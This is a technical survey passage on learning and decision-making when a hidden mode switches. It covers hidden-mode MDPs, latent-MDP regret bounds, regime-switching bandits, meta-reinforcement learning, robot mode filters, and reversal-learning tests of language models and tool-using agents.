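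The simulated road was itself an HM-MDP, so the experiment shows the benefit of the hidden-mode assumptions when they are true. It doesn't show how much worse the HM-MDP learner would do if, for example, the agent's actions influenced the mode. It also measured the learned model's error, not the reward an agent would earn with that model.

The method requires the number of modes in advance. It also ignores exploration, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge, and learns only from the record it is given. If the controller never let cars from the right pass while traffic was heavy on the left, the algorithm can't learn from the record what would have happened if it had.

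### Deciding how many modes there are

Adding modes usually improves a learner's fit to its data, because extra modes can absorb chance patterns. The learner therefore needs a way to favor fewer modes. *Reinforcement Learning In Presence Of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* uses a prior distribution called a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. It sets no upper limit on the number of modes, but gives higher probability to reusing existing modes and to staying in the current one. A further step removes spurious modes.

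An agent can also create modes as it needs them. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced a method for this called reinforcement learning with context detection (RL-CD), where "context" means the mode. The agent keeps a separate model of transitions and rewards for each mode it has encountered. After every step, it scores how well each model predicted what happened and updates that model's running average score. It then uses the model with the best average to choose actions and continues to refine that model. If even the best average falls below a threshold, the agent treats the current mode as new and starts a model for it.

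The agent can therefore reuse its old model when a mode returns and add a mode missing from its list. Da Silva and colleagues found that RL-CD did better than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which don't keep a separate model for each mode.

The threshold creates the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as in other detectors, but here a false alarm also adds a lasting spurious mode, and the agent then divides its experience of one real mode between two models. If the threshold is too lenient, the agent merges two real modes and learns an average that fits neither. RL-CD selects one model at a time instead of keeping a belief, and it doesn't learn which modes tend to follow which. It therefore cannot calculate whether probing is worthwhile.

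### Unknown parameters as part of the hidden state

*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau) includes the unknown model in the hidden state, so that learning becomes part of the planning problem. The agent represents what it knows about each set of probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible probabilities whose parameters are counts. The counts record both an estimate and how much evidence supports it. If the counts for a mode are 9 stays and 1 switch, the expected persistence is 9/10, and one more switch lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82. With counts of 900 and 100, one more switch lowers it only from 0.900 to 0.899.

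In an ordinary MDP, the agent sees every transition and can update the right count, but in a POMDP it doesn't know which hidden states it passed through, so it doesn't know which counts to increase. Ross and colleagues therefore make the counts part of the state, and the agent keeps a belief over combinations of hidden state and counts. After a lobby call, for example, the agent gives some probability to the morning rush being in force, with that mode's count of lobby calls one higher, and some to the quiet mode being in force, with its count one higher instead.

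The enlarged problem is still a POMDP, so its optimal policy accounts for the value of information about the model in the same way as information about the mode. An action that reveals how the evening rush works helps the agent choose better actions later. The agent therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, which addresses the limitation that Choi and colleagues left unresolved.

But planning in a POMDP is hard even when the model is known, and this POMDP is far larger. With three modes, ten steps allow 59,049 mode histories, many of which lead to different counts. Ross and colleagues prove that the agent can cap the counts and still plan almost optimally. They also give approximate methods for tracking the belief and planning. In tests on two small problems, the agent's model and rewards improved with experience. Ross and colleagues assume that the number of hidden states is known,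 and usually that the reward function is too.

### When modes take too long to learn

None of these methods guarantees that an agent will learn a good policy in a reasonable time. For latent MDPs, the exponential lower bound of Kwon and colleagues rules out such a guarantee in general. For S states, A actions, M modes and a permitted loss of ε per episode, the bound is on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes. With 1,000 state-action pairs, (SA/M)^M is about 37 million for three modes and 2 × 10^13 for six.

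The proof uses a problem that resembles a combination lock. One sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one of the modes. Any wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue about which of its actions were right, so the agent can do little better than try all combinations. The problem is hard even though the transitions within each mode are deterministic, because the agent never finds out which mode it was in.

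If the agent learns after each episode which mode it was in, it no longer needs an exponential amount of data, and no further assumption is required. It can keep separate counts for each mode, and its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Regret here is measured against the policy that the agent's planner would produce if given the true model but not the current mode.

The same guarantee holds if the agent can work out the mode from the episode itself. Kwon and colleagues give three conditions that together make this possible:

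- Any two modes must differ by at least δ in every state and for every action. The difference is the sum of the absolute gaps between the probabilities they give to each next state and reward.
- Episodes must be long enough for these differences to add up. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, but halving δ makes it 16 times as long.
- The agent must start with a roughly correct model, since it needs one to recognize the modes.

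In the road problem, if cars arrive on the two sides independently, any two modes differ by 0.4 in every state, so the first condition holds. The condition fails in the shop problem, where low stock hides the level of demand. Earlier work required the modes to differ only for some states and actions, but it needed episodes long enough to visit every state-action pair several times.

Kwon and colleagues remove the need for a good initial model by adding two more conditions. Short sequences of actions must be enough to tell the modes apart statistically, and the agent must already know a way of exploring that reaches every state in every mode. The agent first learns to predict the results of short experiments, then uses these predictions to group episodes by mode. Even a tiny problem with three modes, seven states and two actions needed a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones, and the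 method still failed when δ was below 0.2. They did not know whether differences between the modes are enough on their own.

A hint about the mode at the start of each episode also helps, as when a recommendation service knows a new user's country. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* that with even a weak hint, learning no longer requires exponentially many episodes, provided that different beliefs about the mode imply different probabilities for the hint. But regret over K episodes, measured against the best policy that knows the model and uses the hint, then grows as K^(2/3) rather than √K.

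They prove that this slower rate is unavoidable unless the number of episodes is exponentially large in the number of modes. In their hard example, the agent needs about 1/ε² exploratory episodes to discover an improvement worth ε per episode, and it loses a substantial amount of reward in each of them. If it doesn't explore, it loses ε in each of K episodes. The two total losses are equal when ε is about K^(−1/3), which makes each about K^(2/3).

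### Bandits whose mode keeps switching

In a regime-switching bandit, each arm's payout rate depends on a hidden mode that can change at every step. Regret against a player who sees the mode therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Regime Switching Bandits*, instead measure regret against a player who knows the true model but has to infer the mode from past rewards, and so solves a POMDP. They prove that their method's regret by this measure grows roughly as T^(2/3).

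Other methods achieve regret of roughly T^(1/2), but against weaker benchmarks, such as the best single arm or the best policy that uses only the latest observation. A learner can match either one and still earn less than Zhou and colleagues' benchmark by a fixed amount per round.

Zhou and colleagues' method alternates between exploring and exploiting. In each exploration phase, it pulls arms at random for a fixed number of rounds, then estimates the model with a spectral method. Given the current mode, the previous, current and next observations are independent, so averages over many such triples split into one component per mode. A matrix-like decomposition recovers these components. The spectral method needs no initial guess, and its error has a known bound for a finite amount of data. Zhou and colleagues describe finding such a bound for maximum-likelihood methods such as Baum–Welch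 as an open problem.

The exploitation phases get longer, with the k-th lasting about √k rounds. By then the estimation error has shrunk to about 1/√k, so each exploitation phase, like each exploration phase, adds a roughly constant amount of regret. About T^(2/3) pairs of phases fit into T rounds, so total regret grows as about T^(2/3). The method can't learn from its exploitation phases, because the arms it pulls in them depend on all earlier rewards and the three observations are no longer independent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap between their result and the best known lower bound, T^(1/2).

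The proof assumes that every mode can follow every other, that no mode's average payouts are a weighted combination of the others', and that the switching matrix is invertible. The last condition rules out a mode chosen by a fresh coin toss each round. The proof shows that errors in the estimated model don't build up in the belief over time, but the constants in its bound are very large. In the example with modes A and B, the bound allows the belief to be off by up to 3,240 times the error in the payout rates. If the persistence is 0.99 instead of 0.9, this factor rises to about 390,000, although longer-lasting modes are easier to track in practice.

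Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an example with two arms. The arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in mode 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 in mode 2. The method's regret grew at about the predicted rate, while the regret of three simpler methods, including a sliding window, grew almost linearly. They attribute the almost linear growth to the fact that the simpler methods don't account for the hidden mode, but the published numbers don't support that explanation. Mode 1 follows itself with probability 1/3 and follows mode 2 with probability 3/4, so a player's belief in mode 1 before a pull is always at least 1/3. The second arm is better only when this belief is below 1/9, so the best policy is to pull the first arm every time, and inferring the mode has no benefit. One of the simpler methods has linear regret merely because it never stops pulling a random arm in 10% of rounds.

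The theory also leaves out computing time. Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner can solve the POMDP for any model and find the most favorable model consistent with its data. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) avoid such assumptions and give a learning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time. But the algorithm requires the same condition on observations as their planning method, and HM-MDPs with more than one mode never meet that condition.

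### Rewards that depend on the mode or on the belief

In many applications, the agent sees some information before it acts, as when a bank sees a client's profile before deciding whether to call. Li and Stoltz (2026), in *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, study bandits in which the hidden mode affects both these observed features and the rewards. They compare two reward models. In the more natural one, the expected reward depends on the features, the action and the actual mode. The simpler one, which extends a 2022 model by Nelson and colleagues, replaces the mode with the belief about it that a player who knows the true model would compute from the features alone.

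The two models differ in what can be learned from past rewards, even though averaging the first over the belief gives the second. Suppose a call always earns 1 in good times and 0 in bad times, the persistence is 0.9, and the features carry no information about the mode, so the belief is always 0.5. If rewards depend on the belief, every call earns 0.5 on average, whatever happened before. If rewards depend on the mode, a call made right after a successful one succeeds 90% of the time.

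This matters for learning because the bank's choices depend on past rewards. If it calls more often after successes, most of its calls take place in good times, and it will overestimate what a call earns at a belief of 0.5. This can't happen when rewards depend on the belief. The belief and the observed features then together act as ordinary features, and the reward is a linear function of them plus unpredictable noise, so the learner can use LinUCB, a standard method that fits a linear formula to past rewards and chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Li and Stoltz prove that its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The rate would be T^(1/2) if the learner knew the belief exactly instead of having to estimate it.

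For rewards that depend on the mode, Li and Stoltz have the learner update its reward formula only once every T^(3/4) rounds or so. Between updates, its actions depend only on the features and on a formula based on old rewards. Since modes keep switching, those old rewards carry little information about the current mode, so most of the bias disappears. However, updating less often slows the rate to T^(7/8). They don't prove that this rate is the best possible and suggest that a better argument or algorithm might reach T^(3/4).

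The table compares these guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column shows how many times larger regret becomes when the number of rounds or episodes grows a hundredfold. If regret grew linearly, this would be 100.

| Problem | Result | Benchmark | Regret | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MDP, mode revealed afterward or inferable | Kwon and colleagues (2021) | Planner's policy for the true model | K^(1/2) | 10 |
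| Latent MDP with an early hint | Kwon and colleagues (2023) | Best policy for the true model, using the hint | K^(2/3) | 22 |
| Regime-switching bandit | Zhou and colleagues | Best policy for the true model, using past rewards | T^(2/3) | 22 |
| Bandit with features, reward depends on belief | Li and Stoltz | Best action for the true model, using features only | T^(3/4) | 32 |
| Bandit with features, reward depends on mode | Li and Stoltz | Best action for the true model, using features only | T^(7/8) | 56 |

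No player in the benchmark column sees the mode, but they don't all use the same evidence. Li and Stoltz's benchmark player ignores past rewards even when they are informative. In the bank example, it would keep a belief of 0.5 forever, while a bank that checked whether its last call succeeded would be right about the current mode 90% of the time. A learner can therefore have low regret against this benchmark and still earn much less than it could.

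### An economic case study

Li and Stoltz illustrate their method with a simulated bank that markets a credit product. For each of 50,000 clients, the bank can call, send an email or do nothing. The client profiles come from a public dataset of about 30,000 credit card holders and include age, education, marital status, revenue and a risk score. The hidden mode is either inflation or recession, which affects how often the bank meets each type of client. The highest risk class makes up about 5% of clients during inflation and 36% during a recession.

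The mode also changes which action is best. Compared with doing nothing, calling a client with the lowest risk score and middling revenue raises the expected reward by 0.40 in a recession and lowers it by 0.40 during inflation. A method that ignores the mode has to treat this client the same way in both.

Over 100 runs, ordinary LinUCB, which ignores the mode, had an average regret of 754 at its best settings, and its regret grew almost linearly. The method that estimates beliefs had an average regret of 246 when it updated its reward formula every 37 rounds and 258 when it updated after every round, a difference within the simulation's margin of error. The proof requires infrequent updates, but they made little difference in practice, so the T^(7/8) rate may reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

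Li and Stoltz chose the best settings for each method after seeing the results, which a real bank couldn't do, and a poor setting can greatly increase regret. When the learner that models the modes updated after every round, making its exploration setting 100 times larger than the best value raised regret from 258 to about 2,180. That is nearly three times the regret of ordinary LinUCB, which ignores the modes, at its best setting.

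The simulated economy also changes much faster than a real one. Inflation persists from one client to the next with probability 0.85 and recession with probability 0.8, so a mode lasts only five to seven clients on average. The mode switches thousands of times in 50,000 rounds, so the bank gets plenty of data on how the modes behave. A real bank might contact its 50,000 clients within a single recession and have no data on how the next mode differs.

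## Neural agents that infer the mode from memory

A neural network can learn to track a hidden mode without being given a list of modes, a switching matrix or a filter. Its designers train it on many simulated tasks in which conditions switch, and let it carry a memory from one step to the next. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and only the memory changes as new observations arrive. If training succeeds, the network responds to a switch much as the exact filter would.

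### Why learning to predict can produce a filter

Suppose a network sees a sequence of events and non-events and has to predict the next one. The usual training penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what then happened. For each training sequence, the designer draws a task τ with probability ψ(τ), such as a set of event rates and change points, and generates observations from it. Averaged over tasks, a sequence x has probability

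ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

If the network gives sequences the probabilities ρ(x), its average log loss exceeds that of ξ by

Σ ξ(x) log[ξ(x)/ρ(x)]

where the sum runs over all sequences. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The best predictor is therefore ξ. To predict the next observation, ξ averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the observations so far. This is Bayesian inference, so a network that minimizes average log loss must make the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows how the training tasks were drawn.

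In the earlier example with modes A and B and a persistence of 0.9, the network minimizes its loss by assigning the next event a probability of 0.72 after a long run of events, 0.56 if one non-event follows that run, and 0.39 if two do. These probabilities equal 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the exact filter's belief in mode A. A network that outputs them must hold b in its memory in some form, even though it was not given the number of modes.

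Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that this argument requires some setting of the weights to produce the Bayesian predictions, and training to find that setting. They prove that for a network without memory, however large, there is generally no such setting, because the right prediction depends on the history.

They tested both conditions on sequences of 256 zeros and ones with hidden change points. After each change point, the probability of a one took a new random value. An efficient exact Bayesian method exists for two ways of placing the change points, so they could compare the networks with the best possible predictor. One way puts a change in the middle of the sequence with probability one half, then treats each half the same way, and so on.

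Genewein and colleagues trained several recurrent networks, which compress the past into a fixed-size memory, and a transformer, which can access all earlier observations directly. In the best of ten training runs, every type of network predicted almost as well as the exact method. Only the simplest recurrent network was slightly worse, in one setting. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned the timing and predicted as well as a method that was given the time of every change.

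The networks also learned the assumptions built into their training data. When segment lengths followed a different distribution than in training, networks trained on one of the two sources did about as badly as the exact method with the same wrong assumptions. All networks got worse relative to the exact method on sequences longer than those in training. A designer can correct a filter's switching rate by changing one number, but may have to retrain a network.

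The networks in this test only made predictions and did not choose actions. Earlier event rates also never recurred, so the networks had to detect changes but did not need to recognize old modes.

### Policies that read their own history

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to actions. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current observation and its last action and reward, updates its memory, and outputs a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a long run in each task. Training can therefore reinforce an early action for providing information that increases later rewards. The policy with the highest average reward over the training tasks is the optimal policy of the corresponding POMDP, so it probes whenever doing so increases the expected total reward.

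Algorithm distillation (2023) trains a transformer by imitation instead of reward. The designer records an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks, from its first attempts to competent behavior, and the transformer learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the long history before it. In a new task, the transformer's actions improve as its own history grows. A transformer that perfectly imitates a slow learner will also recover slowly after the mode switches. If the mode never switched in the recorded tasks, the training data contain no examples of recovery.

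Training on reward has a different weakness, because an agent may earn almost the full reward without tracking the hidden state. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) gives an example in which a policy that remembers only the latest symbol earns 71% of the optimum, and one that remembers the last four earns 96%. Five of six training runs peaked between 95% and 105% of the optimum, with sampling noise explaining the scores above 100%. Such scores barely distinguish an agent that tracks the hidden state from one with a four-symbol memory. In another of the paper's tests, reward training left the hidden state about as easy to read from a language model's internal activity as before.

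The effect of reward training also depends on what the agent already tends to do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games played by a Bayesian player, then continued training them with reinforcement learning. The models generally moved toward the optimal policy, switching more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. But if switching was rare in the original games, reinforcement learning made it rarer. The study concerns evidence about fixed puzzle rules, but if the result carries over to changing modes, an agent that has hardly ever seen a successful switch in training is unlikely to discover one through reward.

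### Networks that output a belief

In RL², the belief is mixed up with everything else in the network's memory. *VariBAD* (2019) represents the belief separately. A recurrent encoder processes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a short vector m, which describes the current task. These means and variances serve as an approximate belief. A separate policy network uses the visible state and this belief to choose the action.

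The encoder learns through prediction. During training, decoder networks take a vector m drawn from the belief and predict the task's rewards and transitions, including those still to come. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the quantity that training maximizes at step t as

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t(m) ‖ q_(t−1)(m))

where τ is the whole trajectory, q_t is the belief after t steps and the average is over m drawn from q_t. The first term rewards beliefs that predict the trajectory well, and the second penalizes beliefs that move far from the previous one. The policy learns from reward as usual, but the reward signal doesn't alter the encoder. The decoders are no longer needed after training.

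*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as RL² extended with uncertainty about the task. Because the policy takes this uncertainty as input, it can learn when probing is worthwhile. But the penalty in the formula uses the last belief as the starting point for the next one, which is right only if the task stays the same. When modes can change, the exact filter first moves some probability to the other modes. VariBAD is thus designed for a hidden variable that is fixed during each task, as in a latent MDP.

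LILAC (lifelong latent actor-critic), from *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020), also models how the hidden variable changes. An encoder summarizes each finished episode as a vector, and a recurrent network learns to predict the next episode's vector from the earlier ones. The policy uses this prediction to choose actions from the start of the episode. For example, if the wind turns a little further each day, the agent can adjust before it observes that day's wind.

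The LILAC paper names the HM-MDP as a closely related model and presents continuous hidden variables as its main extension. It argues that LILAC should be less sensitive to the speed of change than an agent that keeps updating one policy, because such an agent lags behind the changes. This advantage depends on changes being predictable and happening between episodes. If the wind turns during an episode, the agent's prediction for that episode is out of date.

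### A test for whether anything is hidden

A designer may not know whether an agent needs memory at all. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test that needs no list of hidden states. It compares two estimates of the same policy's value. The Monte Carlo estimate averages the total rewards that followed each observation. One-step temporal-difference learning instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the next observation summarizes everything relevant. A parameter λ blends the two methods, with 0 for the one-step estimate and 1 for Monte Carlo. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values estimated at two settings of λ:

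Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖

Allen and colleagues illustrate it with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor that always looks the same, and has to turn up if the square was blue and down if it was red. Suppose a correct turn earns 1, a wrong turn earns 0, there is no discounting, and an agent without memory turns up two thirds of the time. The Monte Carlo value is 2/3 for a blue start and 1/3 for a red one. The one-step method gives both a value of 1/2, because both lead to the same-looking corridor, where the average reward is 1/2. The two methods differ by 1/6 for each start, which shows that the agent's observation in the corridor doesn't capture the full state.

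If the agent turned up exactly half the time, all these values would be 1/2 and the difference would disappear. Allen and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare. If any policy has a nonzero λ-discrepancy, almost all policies do, so a small random change to the policy is enough to expose the problem. If the observations contain all relevant information, the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy.

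The λ-discrepancy can be zero even when something is hidden. In one example, the agent sees two colors in turn and has to decide whether they match. Every observation has an expected reward of zero, so the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy. Adding a one-bit memory with random settings usually reveals that something is hidden.

Allen and colleagues consider such cases rare, but they include some simple switching bandits. In the earlier example with two buttons, tracking the 1-point button raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 per round. If the agent observes nothing between rounds, its choices give it no information about the mode. Both methods then estimate the same values, so the λ-discrepancy is zero even though the mode matters. Remembering past actions doesn't help either. The designer has to include the latest action and reward in the observation, which in this example reveals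 the previous mode.

The λ-discrepancy can also guide training. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent agent two value networks with different settings of λ and added the squared difference between their outputs to the training loss. This pushes the memory to store the information it is missing. On all four large problems tested, with 30 runs each, this agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than both an ordinary recurrent agent and an agent without memory. In the largest version of a problem where a robot has to find and sample valuable rocks, the other two agents learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved on that. None of these problems has a mode that keeps switching, so the experiments don't show how fast such a memory recovers from a switch.

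### Old evidence in memory

When a task is fixed, a longer history is nearly always more informative. Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that have fixed weights and adapt through the history in their input, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They argue that a longer history loses this advantage when conditions change. A record from the morning rush becomes misleading when the rush ends, and is useful again the next morning. The agent has to infer both the current rule and which parts of its memory still support it.

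An HM-MDP filter avoids this conflict by storing its model of how each mode behaves separately from its belief about which mode is active. Yesterday's data stay in the model because they are good evidence of how the morning rush behaves, but the belief discounts them because they are poor evidence of whether a rush is happening now. A network with a single memory has to learn this separation. It can store modes from its training in its weights, but it can remember a new mode only through its history. If the memory holds 500 steps and every mode lasts 1,000, it will contain no trace of the new mode by the time that mode returns.

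Which parts of memory are outdated also depends on what changed. Run and Ding note that a change in rewards alters what past feedback means, while a change in transitions alters what past actions show about their consequences. If the controls change, the same recorded action now stands for a different behavior. A memory system that retrieves the most similar or most successful past episodes can therefore retrieve outdated ones.

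Run and Ding argue that average return is not enough to show that an agent adapts. Suppose an agent earns nothing for 50 steps after each switch and the full reward otherwise. If modes last 1,000 steps, it gets 95% of the possible reward, compared with 99.5% for an agent that recovers in five steps. Other differences between the agents can easily hide this gap. If modes last only 100 steps, the slower agent gets 50% and the faster one 95%. Run and Ding recommend reporting performance at each step around a switch, the time to recover, and how much outdated records in memory change the agent's behavior.

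### Robots that estimate the mode explicitly

Some recent systems combine a learned policy or model with a separate estimate of the mode. Murillo-González and Liu's driving robot represents each situation it detects by a discrete symbol. A single learned model of the dynamics takes this symbol as an extra input, so the robot doesn't need a separate model for each terrain. It also doesn't need terrain labels, which earlier methods often took from a simulator. Murillo-González and Liu tested the approach on a ground vehicle, in simulation and outdoors, and on a simulated quadrotor in changing winds. They report that it needed much less data and outperformed reinforcement learning methods and physics-based controllers.

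Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, put an explicit filter around a fixed policy. Their main test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. In each of four modes, a different set of three motors responds to commands in reverse. The mode changes every 250 steps, and the agent knows the four possible patterns but not which one is active.

The method trains one policy for a reference mode. After each step, five networks estimate from the robot's movement which signals reached its motors. A filter compares these estimates with what the last command would have produced in each mode. It assumes a 0.2% chance of a switch per step and shrinks the log-odds from earlier evidence by 2% per step, so old evidence loses half its weight in about 34 steps. The agent then assumes the most likely mode is the true one and reverses the affected commands before sending them.

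The table gives average returns over ten training runs. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning method without memory, RE-SAC-0 is a variant with several value networks, and ESCP uses a recurrent network to infer conditions from recent experience.

| Controller | Mode switches | Mode stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, told the true mode | 3,422 | 3,433 |
| BAPR | 3,297 | 3,404 |
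| RE-SAC-0 | 2,360 | 2,436 |
| SAC | 2,287 | 2,383 |
| Recurrent ESCP | 2,046 | 2,117 |
| Reference policy, no correction | 340 | 560 |

BAPR identified the right mode 98.55% of the time and typically took three steps to detect a switch. But its lead over the other learned controllers was about as large when the mode stayed fixed, and switching reduced all four controllers' returns by only 3–4%. Most of its advantage therefore comes from better control once the mode is known, not from faster recovery after a switch. Unlike the others, it was also given the four patterns, and its estimator was trained on data labeled with the true mode. Zhang and colleagues preregistered their success criteria and report that BAPR missed them, partly because it beat SAC in only seven of the ten runs when eight were required.

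A second experiment compared BAPR with a SAC policy that received the same filter's belief as an input. The task was to move a two-jointed arm to a target, and returns were negative, so scores closer to zero are better. BAPR scored −6.8 and the SAC policy scored −14.4. On this task, knowing how the modes were related apparently helped more than learning a response to each belief from experience. A similar comparison on HalfCheetah was inconclusive.

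The filter itself did not clearly improve the return. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version that judged the mode from the latest step alone. Filtering raised the share of correct guesses from 51% to 81%, but the return was −6.8 with it and −6.5 without it, a difference within the margin of error. One reason is that a wrong guess matters only for motors that are receiving a strong command. Those motors also reveal the mode most clearly, so wrong guesses often do little harm. Delay may be another reason, since the filter scored better when the mode stayed fixed (−5.7 against −6.2) but not when the mode switched every 50 steps.

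Nguyen and Huynh study the opposite case, in which the damaged motor is idle now but will matter in a later task. Their robot makes short test movements and compares its response with those predicted with and without a fault. It estimates which motor has weakened and by how much, and increases the commands to compensate. If the low end of its estimate of the resulting performance is still too poor, it uses a fallback policy.

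On HalfCheetah, the method detected 75% of the faults. The best of seven other ways of choosing test movements, given the same budget, detected 33.5%. When a motor kept only 20% of its strength, the method scored 0.85 on later tasks, against 0.69 for the best competitors. Its advantage disappeared for mild faults, whose effects were hard to tell from noise.

Average return was again a poor measure of how well a method diagnosed faults. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method with the highest return, 0.977, detected only 6% of the faults. Nguyen and Huynh's method detected 55.5% and had a return of 0.973. The return includes runs in which the robot used its fallback policy, so a method can score well without finding the fault.

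### Language models after a reversal

Language models learn to predict text that often changes topic without notice, so the log-loss argument gives some reason to expect them to infer hidden modes. Researchers have begun to test this with reversal learning, a standard psychology task in which the correct responses switch without warning.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a task with four invented words, including "baf" and "zir". Each word required the response "left" or "right", and all four correct responses reversed every 15 to 32 trials. Someone who understands this structure can reverse the other three responses after one error, while someone who learns each word separately has to make four errors. The first trial with a different word after the switch has become apparent therefore distinguishes the two strategies.

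Average accuracy would hide much of this difference. Reversals were 23.5 trials apart on average, so four errors per reversal give an accuracy of 83%, compared with 96% for one error. Zeng and Wang instead counted the sessions in which accuracy on the decisive trial was above chance. Eleven open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, met this standard in 16.2% of sessions, and larger models met it more often. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better, and people did better still. In the sessions that met the standard, the open-weight models got about 80% of the decisive trials right and people got over 90% right. Both figures partly reflect selection, because Zeng and Wang chose the sessions by accuracy on the same trials.

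Additional training on sequences from the task, with new words and trial orders, raised the share of successful sessions from 16.2% to 76.1% and accuracy on the decisive trial from 45% to 77%. This is consistent with the argument that prediction across many switching tasks teaches inference. However, an exact filter would get nearly all of the decisive trials right because the feedback contains no noise.

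Zeng and Wang also trained a simple classifier to read the mode from a model's internal activity for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in successful sessions and 75% in the rest, so the models often represented the mode without using it. When Zeng and Wang trained the models only to represent the mode more consistently across words, the share of successful sessions rose to 43.2%, which suggests that how the models represent the mode affects their behavior.

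*CogJev* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does in a bandit task whose better arm reverses. Minitaur, a small language model fine-tuned on human choices, picked the same arm on all 800 trials, although the probability it gave to that arm varied between 0.56 and 0.93 in response to events.

In the same tests, a model called Nox chose the new best arm 55% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal, and one called Intern chose it 42% of the time. By trials 15–19, Intern was ahead, at 91% to Nox's 83%. Nox has a slightly higher average across the two periods, but which model is better depends on how long a mode lasts. Four other models were still at or below 55% in the later period.

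*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a larger model fine-tuned on human choices, on a task in which the better arm switches once, after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly to the newly better arm. The shift varied greatly between runs, and in some runs Centaur did not shift at all. The paper also shows that a model that merely repeats the previous choice can predict people's choices in this task reasonably well, so a model can have a good average prediction score without any reversal learning.

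*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studies this problem in software agents that schedule meetings. Each agent had three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group worked at a time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each session in three versions. Group B kept working in the first, group A worked again in the second, and group C worked for the first time in the third. The version with no change is a control that shows how well the agent does when there is nothing to adapt to. The table gives the share of tasks completed in the 25 turns after turn 40, averaged over 16 runs.

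| Model | No change | Return to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5, a frontier model at the time, completed most tasks, largely because it hedged by calling several groups of tools at once. This required extra calls, and only about a quarter of its calls after the change to C went to the working group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to call the working group either nearly always or hardly ever, so few of its runs were close to its average.

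The inference in this test is easy because working tools never fail. One failed call proves that a group is not working, so an agent that then tries the others will find the right group after at most two failures. Ye added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each run by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32. The instruction works because working tools never fail here. If they sometimes did, an agent that followed it would abandon good tools after every chance failure. To avoid this, the agent would again need to weigh how often tools fail against how often conditions change.

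## Games: opponents who switch strategy

In a repeated game, the hidden mode can be another player's strategy. Researchers usually study this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

Three strategies for this game recur in the experiments. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Bully always defects.

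Against an opponent that keeps to one strategy, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. The state is the pair of moves from the last round, so there are four states, and the opponent's strategy determines the transition probabilities. Suppose both players cooperated last round and the agent now defects. Tit-for-tat will cooperate once more, so the next state is "agent defected, opponent cooperated". An opponent that has just switched to Bully will defect, so the next state is "both defected".

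If the opponent switches strategies without notice, the game becomes an HM-MDP with one mode per strategy. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) draw this parallel in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*. The agent needs to know the mode because the best reply depends on it. In a long game, the agent should always cooperate with tit-for-tat and always defect against Bully.

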